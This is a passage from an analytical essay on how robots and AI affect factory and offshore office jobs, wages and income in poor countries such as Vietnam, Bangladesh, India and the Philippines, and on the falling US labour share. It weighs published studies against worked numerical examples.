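The gains went mainly to medium- and high-skilled workers. Low-skilled workers lost formal jobs and either moved away or took informal work, which usually comes without social security. Foreign-owned firms grew at the expense of private Vietnamese ones. A district could therefore appear to benefit from robots even if many people who lived there before they arrived were worse off.

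The estimate is too large for robots alone to explain. In a district with 100,000 workers, one more robot per 1,000 workers means 100 robots, and a 6–9% rise in employment means 6,000 to 9,000 jobs, or 60 to 90 jobs per robot. The robots probably arrived with large new factories that also needed many people.

Arias and colleagues try to isolate the robots' contribution, but their method works only if the worldwide growth in an industry's use of robots is unrelated to other changes affecting that industry in Vietnam. That may well be untrue of electronics. The industry was adopting robots around the world just as multinationals were moving production from China to Vietnam, first to spread their risks and later because of trade tensions between China and the United States. Electronics districts would probably have gained jobs in those years even without robots.

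Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler found that Mexico's own robots reduced wage employment, especially among less skilled workers. Total employment didn't fall, because displaced workers took informal jobs. But Faber found no clear effect of Mexico's own robots once he allowed for other differences between areas.

Countries may differ partly because of how much their sales can grow. Suppose better machines raise output per worker by 11%, which lets factories cut their prices by 10%. Kikuchi's 2023 draft assumes that buyers switch readily between countries that make the same kind of good (an elasticity of 6), but not between manufactured goods and other things (an elasticity of 0.5 in one of his simulations). With those values, the results would be:

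| | Goods sold | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only one small exporter cuts its prices | +88% | +69% |
| All producers cut their prices | +5% | −5% |

An exporter that automates alone takes customers from its rivals, so it hires more people even though it needs fewer for each item. If all exporters automate, none gains an advantage, and total sales grow too little to keep all the workers employed. Vietnam was closer to the first case, but other poor countries can't all repeat its success by installing the same machines.

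### More exports without more jobs

An industry's exports can grow quickly without adding jobs if output per worker rises just as fast. Under Development says that Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while employment in the industry stayed flat. If so, exports per worker also tripled, a rise of about 8% a year.

*Under Development* blames automation, but the value of exports per worker can rise for other reasons. If prices had gone up by a fifth, for example, the quantity per worker would have grown 2.5-fold rather than threefold. Factories could also have moved from plain T-shirts to jackets, which sell for more, or organised their sewing lines better. Sewing robots can't have been the cause, because they still cost far more than Bangladeshi workers. If machines were responsible, they were simpler ones, such as automatic cutters.

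A factory that exports three times as much per worker can afford to pay much higher wages, so flat employment hurts the people who would have left farms for factory jobs rather than those who already have them. Suppose an industry with 4 million workers triples its exports without adding workers. If output per worker had only doubled, it would have needed 6 million. The other 2 million remain on farms or in informal work, and are available to replace any garment worker who asks for more pay.

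The country still earns three times as many dollars, so it keeps that benefit of exporting even if the industry stops drawing workers out of farming.

The same trend appears in manufacturing as a whole. According to Under Development, manufacturing jobs in Britain, Sweden and Italy began to decline when income per head was around $35,000 in today's money. By then, factories in some of the early industrialisers had employed up to a third of the workforce. In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, the decline began at about $1,800.

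### Other causes of the missing factory jobs

Chinese competition is the most obvious reason, besides machines, why factories in poor countries employ fewer people than they once might have. China sells many of the same goods to both rich and poor countries. Kugler and colleagues' estimate of the harm that American robots did in Colombia shrank by almost a third when they allowed for Chinese imports, so ignoring China would have meant attributing some of the damage from Chinese competition to robots.

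Trade policy also affects manufacturing employment. In a study of India in progress in 2024, Kikuchi and co-authors Tishara Garg and Edward Wiles found that the share of workers in manufacturing fell more in districts where tariffs had come down further. Tariffs had protected local factories, which then lost some customers to cheaper imports. The economists argue that opening to trade can help explain both India's early loss of factory jobs and its reliance on services for growth. But lower tariffs don't always have this effect. Vietnam cut its average tariff on manufactured goods from 16.6% to 1.1%, and its export factories thrived, probably helped by cheaper imported parts and better access to foreign markets.

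Demand also changes as countries get richer. If factories everywhere become twice as productive and halve their prices, people buy only about 41% more goods at the elasticity of 0.5 used above, so factories need about 29% fewer workers. People spend more of their income on services, and workers move into services too.

Kikuchi's 2023 draft includes a simulation that combines this shift in demand with automation. In the simulation, manufacturing's share of the Southern economy rises and then falls, and it peaks lower and falls sooner when Northern factories automate faster. Automation abroad can therefore bring forward a decline that would have happened anyway. Kikuchi chose the growth rates for illustration, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how much earlier the decline would come in any real country.

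## Whether AI is replacing office work done abroad

A poor country that can't create many factory jobs might sell office work instead. Indians write software and Filipinos answer phone calls for companies in rich countries, and AI can now do part of both jobs. Export revenue and employment in these industries are still growing in both countries. But employment is growing more slowly than revenue, and employers in South Asia are advertising fewer of the jobs that AI can most easily do.

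### Work without freight

In the garment example, production moved north once the saving on wages no longer covered freight and tariffs. Office work such as answering emails can be done abroad without any shipping costs.

Suppose an hour of customer support costs $20 in the North. In the South it costs $5, plus $3 to train and supervise people at a distance. Software can do an hour's worth of the work for 50 cents in either place:

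| Share of work done by software | Cost, North | Cost, South | Human work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.00 | $8.00 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | $4.40 | $2.00 | 12 minutes |
| 95% | $1.48 | $0.88 | 3 minutes |
| 100% | $0.50 | $0.50 | None |

As long as some office work still needs people, it is cheaper to do in the South, so firms have no reason to move it back to the North. The danger for the South is that less and less of this work will remain.

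Software can also spread much faster than sewing robots, because a supplier can copy a program for almost nothing and sell it to thousands of clients. Remote workers compete with it directly, because both deliver their work over the internet. The price of software could therefore cap office workers' wages long before the price of robots caps the wages of people who sew.

### Basic and advanced AI

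The effect on trade may depend on how capable the AI is. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026) models a world with one advanced and one emerging region. In the model's firms, most people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to someone who knows more.

Suppose a routine worker handles ten cases an hour and can solve eight of them. A problem solver needs six minutes for each of the other two, so she can support five workers. Before AI, the advanced region specialises in solving problems and the emerging region in routine work, as when a call centre in Manila refers difficult complaints to a head office in Chicago.

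AI then turns computing power into agents, each of which can replace a person with a given amount of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs assume that all the computing power is in the advanced region, since most data centres are in rich countries. What happens next depends on the agents' knowledge:

- **Basic AI:** If the agents know only as much as a routine worker, firms use them for routine work. In the example, 500 agents would need 100 more problem solvers, so the most knowledgeable people in the emerging region move up into that role. The advanced region needs less routine work from abroad and exports less problem solving. Trade could even reverse, with the emerging region solving problems for the advanced one.
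- **Advanced AI:** If the agents know as much as the best-informed people, firms use them to solve problems. In the example, 100 agents could support 500 more routine workers, many of them in the emerging region. Offshoring grows, and each region specialises further in what it already did.

The leading models of late 2026 are much closer to the advanced case. Raymond and Dillon (2026) write in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that language models rival or exceed people at some tasks in mathematics, law, finance and software. If the theory is right, routine office work should be moving to poor countries faster than before.

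An AI that can solve difficult cases can usually handle easy ones too. Firms will leave the easy ones to people only if computing power is more valuable elsewhere or labour is cheap enough, so more offshoring need not mean good wages. The theory also hasn't been tested against trade data, since the paper's replication code (2025) uses only simulations.

AI's autonomy matters as well as its knowledge. According to a 2025 Princeton summary of Talamàs's work, an autonomous agent can work on a project as a colleague would, while a non-autonomous one can only advise people who get stuck. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* warns that autonomous AI could replace the least knowledgeable workers, or leave them with the worst managers because the best ones prefer to work with AI.

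Poor countries can do little about this on their own. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a worldwide ban on autonomous AI would shift income towards less skilled workers but also reduce output. If only the emerging region banned it, its less skilled workers would gain little and its most knowledgeable people would lose.

### How AI could send more work abroad

A simpler reason to expect more offshoring is that AI could make it easier to work with staff abroad. Companies keep some jobs at home because foreign staff would need too much training or would struggle to understand customers and colleagues. Suppose a job costs $20 an hour in the North and $5 in the South, but the difficulties of distance add $16, so the job stays in the North. If AI translation and instant answers to staff questions halve the cost of distance to $8, the Southern worker costs $13 and the job moves.

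Early evidence supports this. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that exports on eBay rose by 17.5% after the site began using AI to translate listings. That evidence is about a decade old and concerns trade in goods, but language is an obstacle in call centres too.

A 2023 study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, found that an AI assistant that suggested what to say raised their productivity by 14% on average. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites the 2025 version, which puts the gain at 15% and finds that less experienced workers gained most. The assistant worked much like the problem solver in Ide and Talamàs's firms, while people still dealt with the customers. That arrangement is now dated because newer systems can handle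 many conversations alone.

Even an assistant that only gives advice can reduce employment. If each agent handles 14% more enquiries an hour, the same number of enquiries takes 12% fewer hours of work. Employment rises only if companies want to handle over 14% more enquiries.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that as AI makes call centres cheaper, companies serve more customers in more markets. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

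Raymond and Dillon looked for a shift in hiring to India among firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, and found none. A year after firms had a chance to adopt Copilot, their hiring of technical staff was about 6% lower in India than it would otherwise have been, and 3% lower in their home countries. The margin of error for India is wide, from a fall of 35% to a rise of 36%, so the result is only weak evidence against either prediction.

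### India's exports and jobs

India's technology industry is still growing. These estimates come from the industry association Nasscom, through Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) and DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook*:

| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $297bn | $315bn | +6.1% |
| Exports | $233bn | $246bn | +5.6% |
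| Employees | 5.82m | 5.95m | +2.3% |
| Net new jobs | 133,000 | 135,000 | +1.5% |

If employment had grown as fast as revenue, the industry would have added about 355,000 people instead of 135,000. As with Bangladesh's garment exports, higher prices and more valuable work may explain part of the difference. Nasscom's figures include engineering, software products and hardware as well as outsourced office work. Nasscom also names foreign companies' own offices in India as one of the industry's main sources of growth, which suggests companies are still moving work there.

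The large contractors have grown more slowly. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the top five added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier. The earlier figure was low mainly because the largest of them, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), was laying off nearly 20,000 people. EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) reports that Infosys, another of the five, had 332,542 employees, only 551 more than a year earlier.

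These firms still recruit many graduates. TCS took on 10,000 in the September quarter (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Its total workforce grew by only 4,258 (the headline's 4,458 is wrong), so among other staff, about 5,700 more people left than joined. Infosys hired 8,000 graduates in six months and aims for 20,000 over the year. Wipro had hired only 1,000 but plans to match last year's 7,500.

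Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, sees the largest losses among people with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She says AI has reduced the need for routine work in these roles, while hiring in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity is growing by around 16% a year. Business Standard reported that Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed in February 2026 that campus hiring of graduates had also fallen across the industry.

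### Fewer job listings, more exports

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on hiring in the region comes from the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025). After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, monthly job listings in South Asia fell by around 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI could most easily take over, compared with other occupations. Upper-middle-skilled and entry-level workers were hit hardest. The data come from the research firm Lightcast, whose database has 28 million listings from 2020 to 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*

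The 20% fall is relative to other occupations. If listings in those rose by 10%, for example, listings in the exposed occupations would have fallen by only 12%. Listings also measure advertised vacancies rather than employment, and firms that recruit graduates on campus may not advertise those posts online. The jobs at risk, which are highly exposed to AI and not of a kind it tends to complement, make up only 7% of jobs in South Asia, compared with 15% in other emerging markets.

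Over roughly the same period, India sold more computer services abroad. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, describes rapid adoption of AI in business process outsourcing, the industry that runs call centres and back offices for other companies. Hiring in the industry slowed while exports surged. The presentation's export figures start before ChatGPT's release and run to mid-2025.

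This is consistent with Indian exporters using AI to do more work with fewer recruits. It is harder to reconcile with foreign clients replacing Indian contractors with AI, since that would have reduced exports.

Some of the fall in hiring may have had other causes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT's release. Raymond and Dillon found that the average monthly hiring rate also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7% at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024. Higher interest rates and a correction after hiring sprees during the pandemic are possible reasons.

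### The Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In June, Ayeng's *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (2026) reported that the industry's targets for 2026 were 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion. Contact centres, which one might expect AI to damage first, had 1.68 million full-time employees, up 4%, according to industry figures in Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026).

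The industry is less confident about the next few years. In July its association, IBPAP, cut its revenue and employment forecasts for 2028 (菲律宾商报, *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測*, 2026). It now expects 2028 revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion (Quiambao, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, 2026). That implies growth of 2.7% to 8.1% a year from 2025.

Jobs may grow more slowly still. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue keeps rising while employment growth slows. In September IBPAP's outgoing head, Jack Madrid, said the industry's strategy had shifted from adding staff to building skills in AI and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

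Slok cites the Philippines as evidence that AI isn't displacing offshore workers. Employment in what he describes as the country's call centre industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. Most of that growth came before AI could hold a conversation, but employment has kept rising since then, which is evidence against mass replacement.

His other evidence, that unemployment fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, is much weaker, partly because 2021 was a pandemic year. The industry is also too small for job losses there to change the national rate much. The Philippines has a labour force of roughly 50 million, so if a tenth of outsourcing workers lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points.

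### Why hiring falls first

An exporter's revenue depends on how much work it sells and at what price. The number of staff it needs depends on the amount of work and on output per worker. The number it hires is the change in staff plus replacements for people who leave. AI can therefore move revenue, staff numbers and hiring in different directions.

Take an outsourcing firm with 1,000 employees, of whom 13% leave each year, about the rate at TCS. Without AI, its business grows by 10%. With AI, each worker produces 10% more, and the firm cuts its prices by 5% and wins slightly more work:

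| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | +10% | +12% |
| Output per worker | No change | +10% |
| Price | No change | −5% |
| Revenue | +10% | +6% |
| Headcount | +10% | +2% |
| People hired in the year | 230 | 148 |

The figures are invented, but growth in revenue and headcount with AI is close to what Nasscom reports. Hiring is 36% lower than it would have been without AI, although the firm is still growing. If output per worker rose by 28% instead, the firm could reduce its headcount by an eighth without layoffs, by not replacing people who left.

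Raymond and Dillon provide the best evidence that this happens. They studied 5,414 multinationals that already stored their code on GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft, Dillon's employer. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed, and a review was a convenient time to buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms with early and late reviews, which avoids the problem that fast-growing firms tend to adopt AI sooner.

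Among firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review, hiring of technical staff fell by 29% within a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell most, by roughly 40%. Firms didn't lay off more people, and the total number of technical staff showed no clear change. The average firm had 8,000 employees, so hiring 16 fewer people a quarter amounted to only 0.2% of its workforce.

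Hiring and job listings should therefore show substitution first, at least when exporters themselves adopt AI. Headcount falls more slowly, and revenue may never fall. But hiring also drops whenever business is bad, so a fall is good evidence of substitution only if the amount of work holds up. In India, listings fell while exports held up, at least until mid-2025.

If clients use AI to do the work themselves, the earliest signs would be lower prices and fewer new contracts. Revenue might take years to reflect this, because existing contracts have to run out first. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (November 2026) reported that Indian firms faced pressure on prices and disruption from AI, and that analysts now expected demand to recover later than they had previously forecast. Pressure on prices and a delayed recovery in demand are more worrying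 signs for India than slow hiring.

Headcount can also mislead when firms count only permanent employees, because it would miss some of the people still doing the work. Contract staffing in Indian IT grew by 10.1% in the year to March 2026, compared with 2.3% for permanent jobs, according to IANS's *Contract staffing in India's tech sector grows four times faster* (2026). But contract workers are easier to drop if AI takes over their tasks.

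### What freelancers earn

Freelancers usually work from one small job to the next, so their market responds faster. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* summarises research by Demirci and colleagues on a leading freelance platform. They found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to work that is harder to automate. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after AI image generators appeared.

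Translators' posted hourly rates on Upwork also fell, by more than 20% in the figures Mousa cites, as one would expect when cheap software can do most of a job. But a posted rate is only what a translator asks for, and the average also falls when expensive translators leave the site.

Actual earnings fell less, at least for writers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on Upwork that found writers had 2% fewer jobs and earned 5% less each month, which implies that pay per job fell by about 3%. Web developers completed more work and earned more. Freelancers live in both rich and poor countries, so these results show how AI affects remote work in general, rather than how much poor countries have lost.

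### Paying for the AI

Export revenue can also overstate what a country earns, because exporters pay part of it to foreign AI companies. The rest may still be worth having, since an exporter without the software might have lost the client.

*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses a model of a small economy to show that firms that sell to local customers are in a worse position. An accounting firm that replaces clerks with foreign AI sends money abroad but earns no foreign currency to pay for it. The danger is greatest when wages have already fallen as low as people will accept, because displaced clerks then don't find other work.

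In a calculation with figures based on Brazil, further use of AI in local services reduces the country's output, after subtracting what it pays for the AI, if foreign suppliers keep more than about 15% of the cost saving. The threshold is about 66% for exporters, who can use AI to sell more abroad. Consumers may still benefit from cheaper services. But a country could keep its call-centre exports and lose income elsewhere, as its banks, shops and accountants start to import work that local people used to do.

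## Whether income has moved from workers to asset owners

American workers now get a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947, and automation has taken away some jobs that paid workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Both facts fit the claim that bargaining power has shifted. But the best studies of automation measure what workers lost rather than what owners gained, and American figures can't show whether income has moved out of poor countries.

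If the claim is right, workers should receive a smaller share of income and lose wage premiums when machines take over their jobs. Pay should also be lower where employers could automate but haven't yet. Owners of scarce things that machines need should earn more than a normal return.

### The American labour share

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8% for American businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in the series. According to S&P Global (2026), it averaged 62.4% in the 1980s, 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020.

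A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is everything the economy earns, including profits, rents and some taxes. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth some $330 billion a year.

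Real pay can rise even while workers' share of income falls, but in the latest year it fell slightly. Hourly pay rose by 3.7% in the year to the second quarter, slightly less than consumer prices, while output per hour rose by 2.2%.

Inflation may explain much of the latest fall, because the labour share depends on prices as well as pay:

labour share = labour cost per unit of output ÷ price per unit of output

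Pay rose by 3.7% and output per hour by 2.2%, so the labour cost of a unit of output rose by 1.4%. If businesses had raised their prices by 3%, for example, the labour share would have fallen from 53.6% to 52.8%, even with no new robots. The pattern was the same at companies outside finance, where labour cost per unit rose by 0.4% over the year while profit per unit rose by 17.8%.

*The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that some of the income that workers didn't get since 2015 went to the government. Gross domestic income includes taxes on production and imports, so a tariff can lower the labour share. If employees earn $50 out of $100 and a new tariff adds $1 to prices and to government revenue, their share falls to 49.5% although they earn as much as before.

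Economists also disagree about how much of the long-term decline in the labour share comes from changes in how business income is recorded, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). A dentist who owns her practice, for instance, may take most of her income as profit rather than salary. This lowers the measured labour share, even though she is both the worker and the owner.

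### Why the share can't identify the cause

Even a real fall in the labour share can have many causes. Take a firm that produces $100 of value, pays $60 in wages, spends $10 on replacing worn-out machines and keeps $30 as profit:

| | Value produced | Wages | Replacing machines | Profit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $60 | $10 | $30 | 60% |
| Machines replace workers but cost as much as they save | $100 | $50 | $20 | $30 | 50% |
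| Machines replace workers and cost little | $100 | $50 | $12 | $38 | 50% |
| A union loses a pay dispute | $100 | $50 | $10 | $40 | 50% |
| A rival closes and the firm raises its prices | $120 | $60 | $10 | $50 | 50% |

The labour share falls to 50% in every case, but the owners gain nothing if the machines cost as much as they save. The owners gain most when a rival closes, which is unrelated to automation. Neither American measure subtracts the cost of replacing machines, which grows when firms buy more computers and software because these soon go out of date.

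New technology doesn't always replace workers. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes automation from technology that makes workers better at their existing tasks, improves existing machines or creates new tasks for people. Each has a different effect on labour's share of income, so a country could automate quickly and still have a stable share if it created enough new tasks for workers.

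Labour's share of American income has been falling since the early 2000s, when robots were spreading but imports from China were also surging, so the timing doesn't establish whether robots caused the decline. Today's AI arrived too late to have started it.

Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that technology, globalisation and other commonly cited causes reduce labour's share of income mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power. They measure that power by what it costs a worker to lose her job. For example, a worker who earns $1,000 a week and would spend 20 weeks looking for another job on benefits of $400 a week would lose $12,000. If automation extended the search to 30 weeks, she would lose $18,000 and have more reason to accept a poor offer. But a recession would have the same effect, so evidence that bargaining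 power affects labour's share doesn't show that robots weakened it.

### Jobs that paid a premium

Acemoglu and Restrepo come closer to isolating the effect of automation. They used American data from 1980 to 2016 to compare groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as education, that had lost more or less of their work to machines. They also looked at who lost most within each group.

Within a group of workers, the largest pay losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's pay. If automation only reduced demand for the group's work, everyone's pay should fall by a similar proportion. Workers in that range would be expected to have unusually good jobs for their qualifications, such as a machinist in a well-paid car plant. Acemoglu and Restrepo then checked this with more direct signs that a job pays a premium, such as low quit rates and sharp drops in pay for workers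 who lose the job.

On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. Losing this premium explains a fifth of the fall in exposed groups' wages relative to other groups, and lower demand for their work explains most of the rest. Together, these effects account for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups since 1980.

This is good evidence that workers lost but weak evidence that owners gained. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings would have raised American productivity by 3% over the period, and that the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain. Much of what workers lost therefore went to nobody, as in the earlier example of a union wage. Their model also assumes that machines sell for what they cost to make and that competition keeps prices down to costs, so owners cannot earn a rent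 in it.

In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) similarly assume that machines don't become more expensive as firms buy more of them. In their model, automation always raises the average wage, though some workers lose. They acknowledge that wages would do worse if the cost of machines rose with demand. It would rise if machines needed scarce energy or land, so the assumption excludes the case in which asset owners should gain most.

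Their model does help explain which workers lose. Firms save little by replacing people on very low pay, so automation has mostly affected people in the middle of the American wage distribution. Low pay protects workers at the bottom, just as it still protects sewing workers in Bangladesh. Once machines become cheap enough, they take over the lowest-paid tasks too, and the lowest-paid workers then suffer most. In a simulation based on American wages since 1980, Acemoglu and Loebbing predict that AI will increase inequality more than a repeat of the automation of 1980 to 2016 would.

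### Pay where robots are only a threat

Employers may gain bargaining power from robots they never buy. In standard models, a worker's hourly wage equals what an extra hour of her work adds to output, so technology that makes her more productive also raises her pay. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, point out that this prediction doesn't fit the period since the early 2000s, when the labour share fell and wages stagnated.

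In Leduc and Liu's (2024) bargaining model, the threat of automation holds back pay because it grows in booms, when workers could otherwise demand more. The model reproduces the large swings in American unemployment and the much smaller movements in wages. This makes the threat a plausible explanation for weak wage growth, but Leduc and Liu infer its strength from the behaviour of the whole economy, not from observed wage negotiations.

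In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) looked for the effect in survey data on American workers. He found that wages were lower in occupations that machines could take over, even where firms hadn't adopted the machines. Pay also rose less with experience in these occupations. But such jobs also tend to be easy to move abroad, so the threat of offshoring could have held down the same workers' pay.

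Arnoud's result also can't show which of the two bargaining rules described earlier is right. Under either rule, a robot that is cheap enough to use can push pay down so far that the firm has no reason to buy it, leaving low pay and no robots, as he found. Showing that firms can use robots to push down pay before that point would take evidence from jobs where robots still cost more than people.

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, has a stronger design. He used data on German manufacturers from 1997 to 2018 to compare workers' pay with the revenue they bring in:

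markdown = revenue from one more hour of work ÷ hourly wage

At the average manufacturer, workers received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in, which is a markdown of about 1.27. A higher markdown means the employer has more power.

Byambasuren then compared local areas whose industries were adopting robots at different rates, using robot adoption in other rich European countries as an instrument. In East Germany, where unions are weaker, more exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers who do routine tasks.

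This is the best evidence here that robots shift bargaining power, but it has limits. Robots that displace people at one factory also leave more people looking for work nearby, which would strengthen other employers even if they never threatened to automate. Across German manufacturing as a whole, markdowns have fallen since 1997, most sharply after the 2009 recession. Employers lost power overall while Germany became one of the world's heaviest users of robots, so other forces must have outweighed any effect of automation.

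Arnoud and Byambasuren also disagree about unions. Arnoud found that the threat of automation reduced wages more where unions were stronger, while Byambasuren found that in Germany it increased employers' power where unions were weaker. Both findings can be true, because a strong union may win a wage premium that its members can then lose, but may also be able to resist a threat that would force other workers to give way. Byambasuren suggests that it matters whether different kinds of workers bargain together, since a union that also represents people whom robots can't replace has more to bargain with.

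### Robots and foreign investment

*Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?*, a World Bank paper by de Nicola, Tan and Tang (2026), found that companies in heavily automated industries built more factories abroad. This is evidence against the idea that robots at home have made poor countries less useful to multinationals. The paper covers investment in new sites and expansions between 65 countries from 2003 to 2021, and compares industries within the same pair of countries in the same year.

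In the simple comparisons, 10% more robots in the investing country's industry were associated with 0.6–0.9% more investment abroad. When de Nicola and colleagues used robots in the five countries with the most similar income per head as an instrument, the estimate rose to about 8% (margin of error roughly 3% to 14%).

This estimate deserves caution because it grows almost ninefold with a change of method. As with the trade estimates of Artuc and colleagues, the instrumented estimate could include some offshoring that would have happened without robots. The direction of the effect is more believable because it matches Artuc and colleagues' finding that robots raised rich countries' imports from poor ones.

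In the simple comparison, about 70% of the increase came from more projects. Another 22% came from more capital per job, while the number of jobs per project showed no clear change. Nearly all the extra investment was in manufacturing. Robots had no clear effect on investment in call centres and other support services, or in shops and sales offices. This suggests that automated factories needed more parts from abroad, and that their owners built plants there to make them.

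An earlier World Bank study, *Have Robots Grounded the Flying Geese?* (Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar, 2019), found signs that the effect could reverse. It concluded that automation in rich countries was increasing foreign investment in more than two-thirds of the sample, and was still increasing it, but by less and less, in another quarter. Only 3% of the sample had passed the point at which more automation reduced the growth of investment. The main estimates of de Nicola and colleagues couldn't detect such a turning point, because they assume that a 10% increase in robots has the same percentage effect however many robots an industry already has.

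Robots in the host country may attract investment too. In the simple comparisons, 10% more robots went with about 2% more investment, but the estimate meant to isolate cause and effect is too imprecise to be useful. In the paper's results by type of investment, robots in host countries are linked to more investment in manufacturing and less in support services, with no clear effect on sales, retail or logistics. These results don't support the claim in the paper's conclusion that such robots discourage manufacturing investment and encourage investment in logistics and shops.

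A host country can attract more investment without getting better terms. Suppose ten foreign factories each pay a country $6 million a year in tax, for a total of $60 million. If two more arrive but competition from neighbouring countries cuts the tax to $4 million per factory, the country collects only $48 million. De Nicola and colleagues measured the value of projects and the jobs they created. Their results are evidence that host countries hadn't lost their appeal to investors by 2021, which should have helped them to bargain. But the study didn't measure taxes, subsidies or purchases from local suppliers, so it doesn't show what the countries obtained.

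### Profits that cross borders

The labour share is a poor guide to whether a country is losing income to foreign owners. Suppose a factory in Vietnam adds $10 million of value a year and pays $5 million in wages, so its labour share is 50%. It then starts paying a foreign company $1 million a year for the software that runs its robots. If sales and wages stay the same, its value added falls to $9 million and its labour share rises to 56%. The workers appear to be doing better, although their wages have not changed and $1 million a year now leaves the country.

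The remaining $4 million also counts towards Vietnam's domestic income, even if the factory's owners live in South Korea. Measuring how much of the income from automation stays in Vietnam would therefore require data on the profits and licence fees that firms send abroad, as well as the labour share.

Companies' tax arrangements also make the labour share harder to interpret. If an American software company receives the $1 million at home, the fee adds to American profits and lowers the American labour share. If it collects the fee through a subsidiary in Ireland, the profit appears in Ireland's figures instead. American owners could therefore be earning more from automation abroad than the American labour share reflects.

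Comparing the American labour share with those of China or Bangladesh is also difficult because many more people there work for themselves. A farmer's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her land, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. If they count only employees' pay, the labour share can rise simply because farmers take factory jobs. In an economy where 50 employees earn $2 each, 50 farmers earn $1 each and the owners of firms get $50, employees receive half of the $200 total. If ten farmers become employees at the same $2 wage, employees receive 57% of $210, even though the wage hasn't risen.

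Studies of individual workers avoid this problem. Those from Mexico and Colombia, described earlier, suggest that some workers lost jobs or pay because of American robots. But the studies didn't trace where the money went. Some of it may have gone to the owners of American factories, and some to American consumers through lower prices.

In Bangladesh's garment industry, sewing robots are still too expensive to be a convincing threat. The large rise in the minimum wage in 2026 suggests robots aren't yet holding down pay, though part of the increase made up for inflation.
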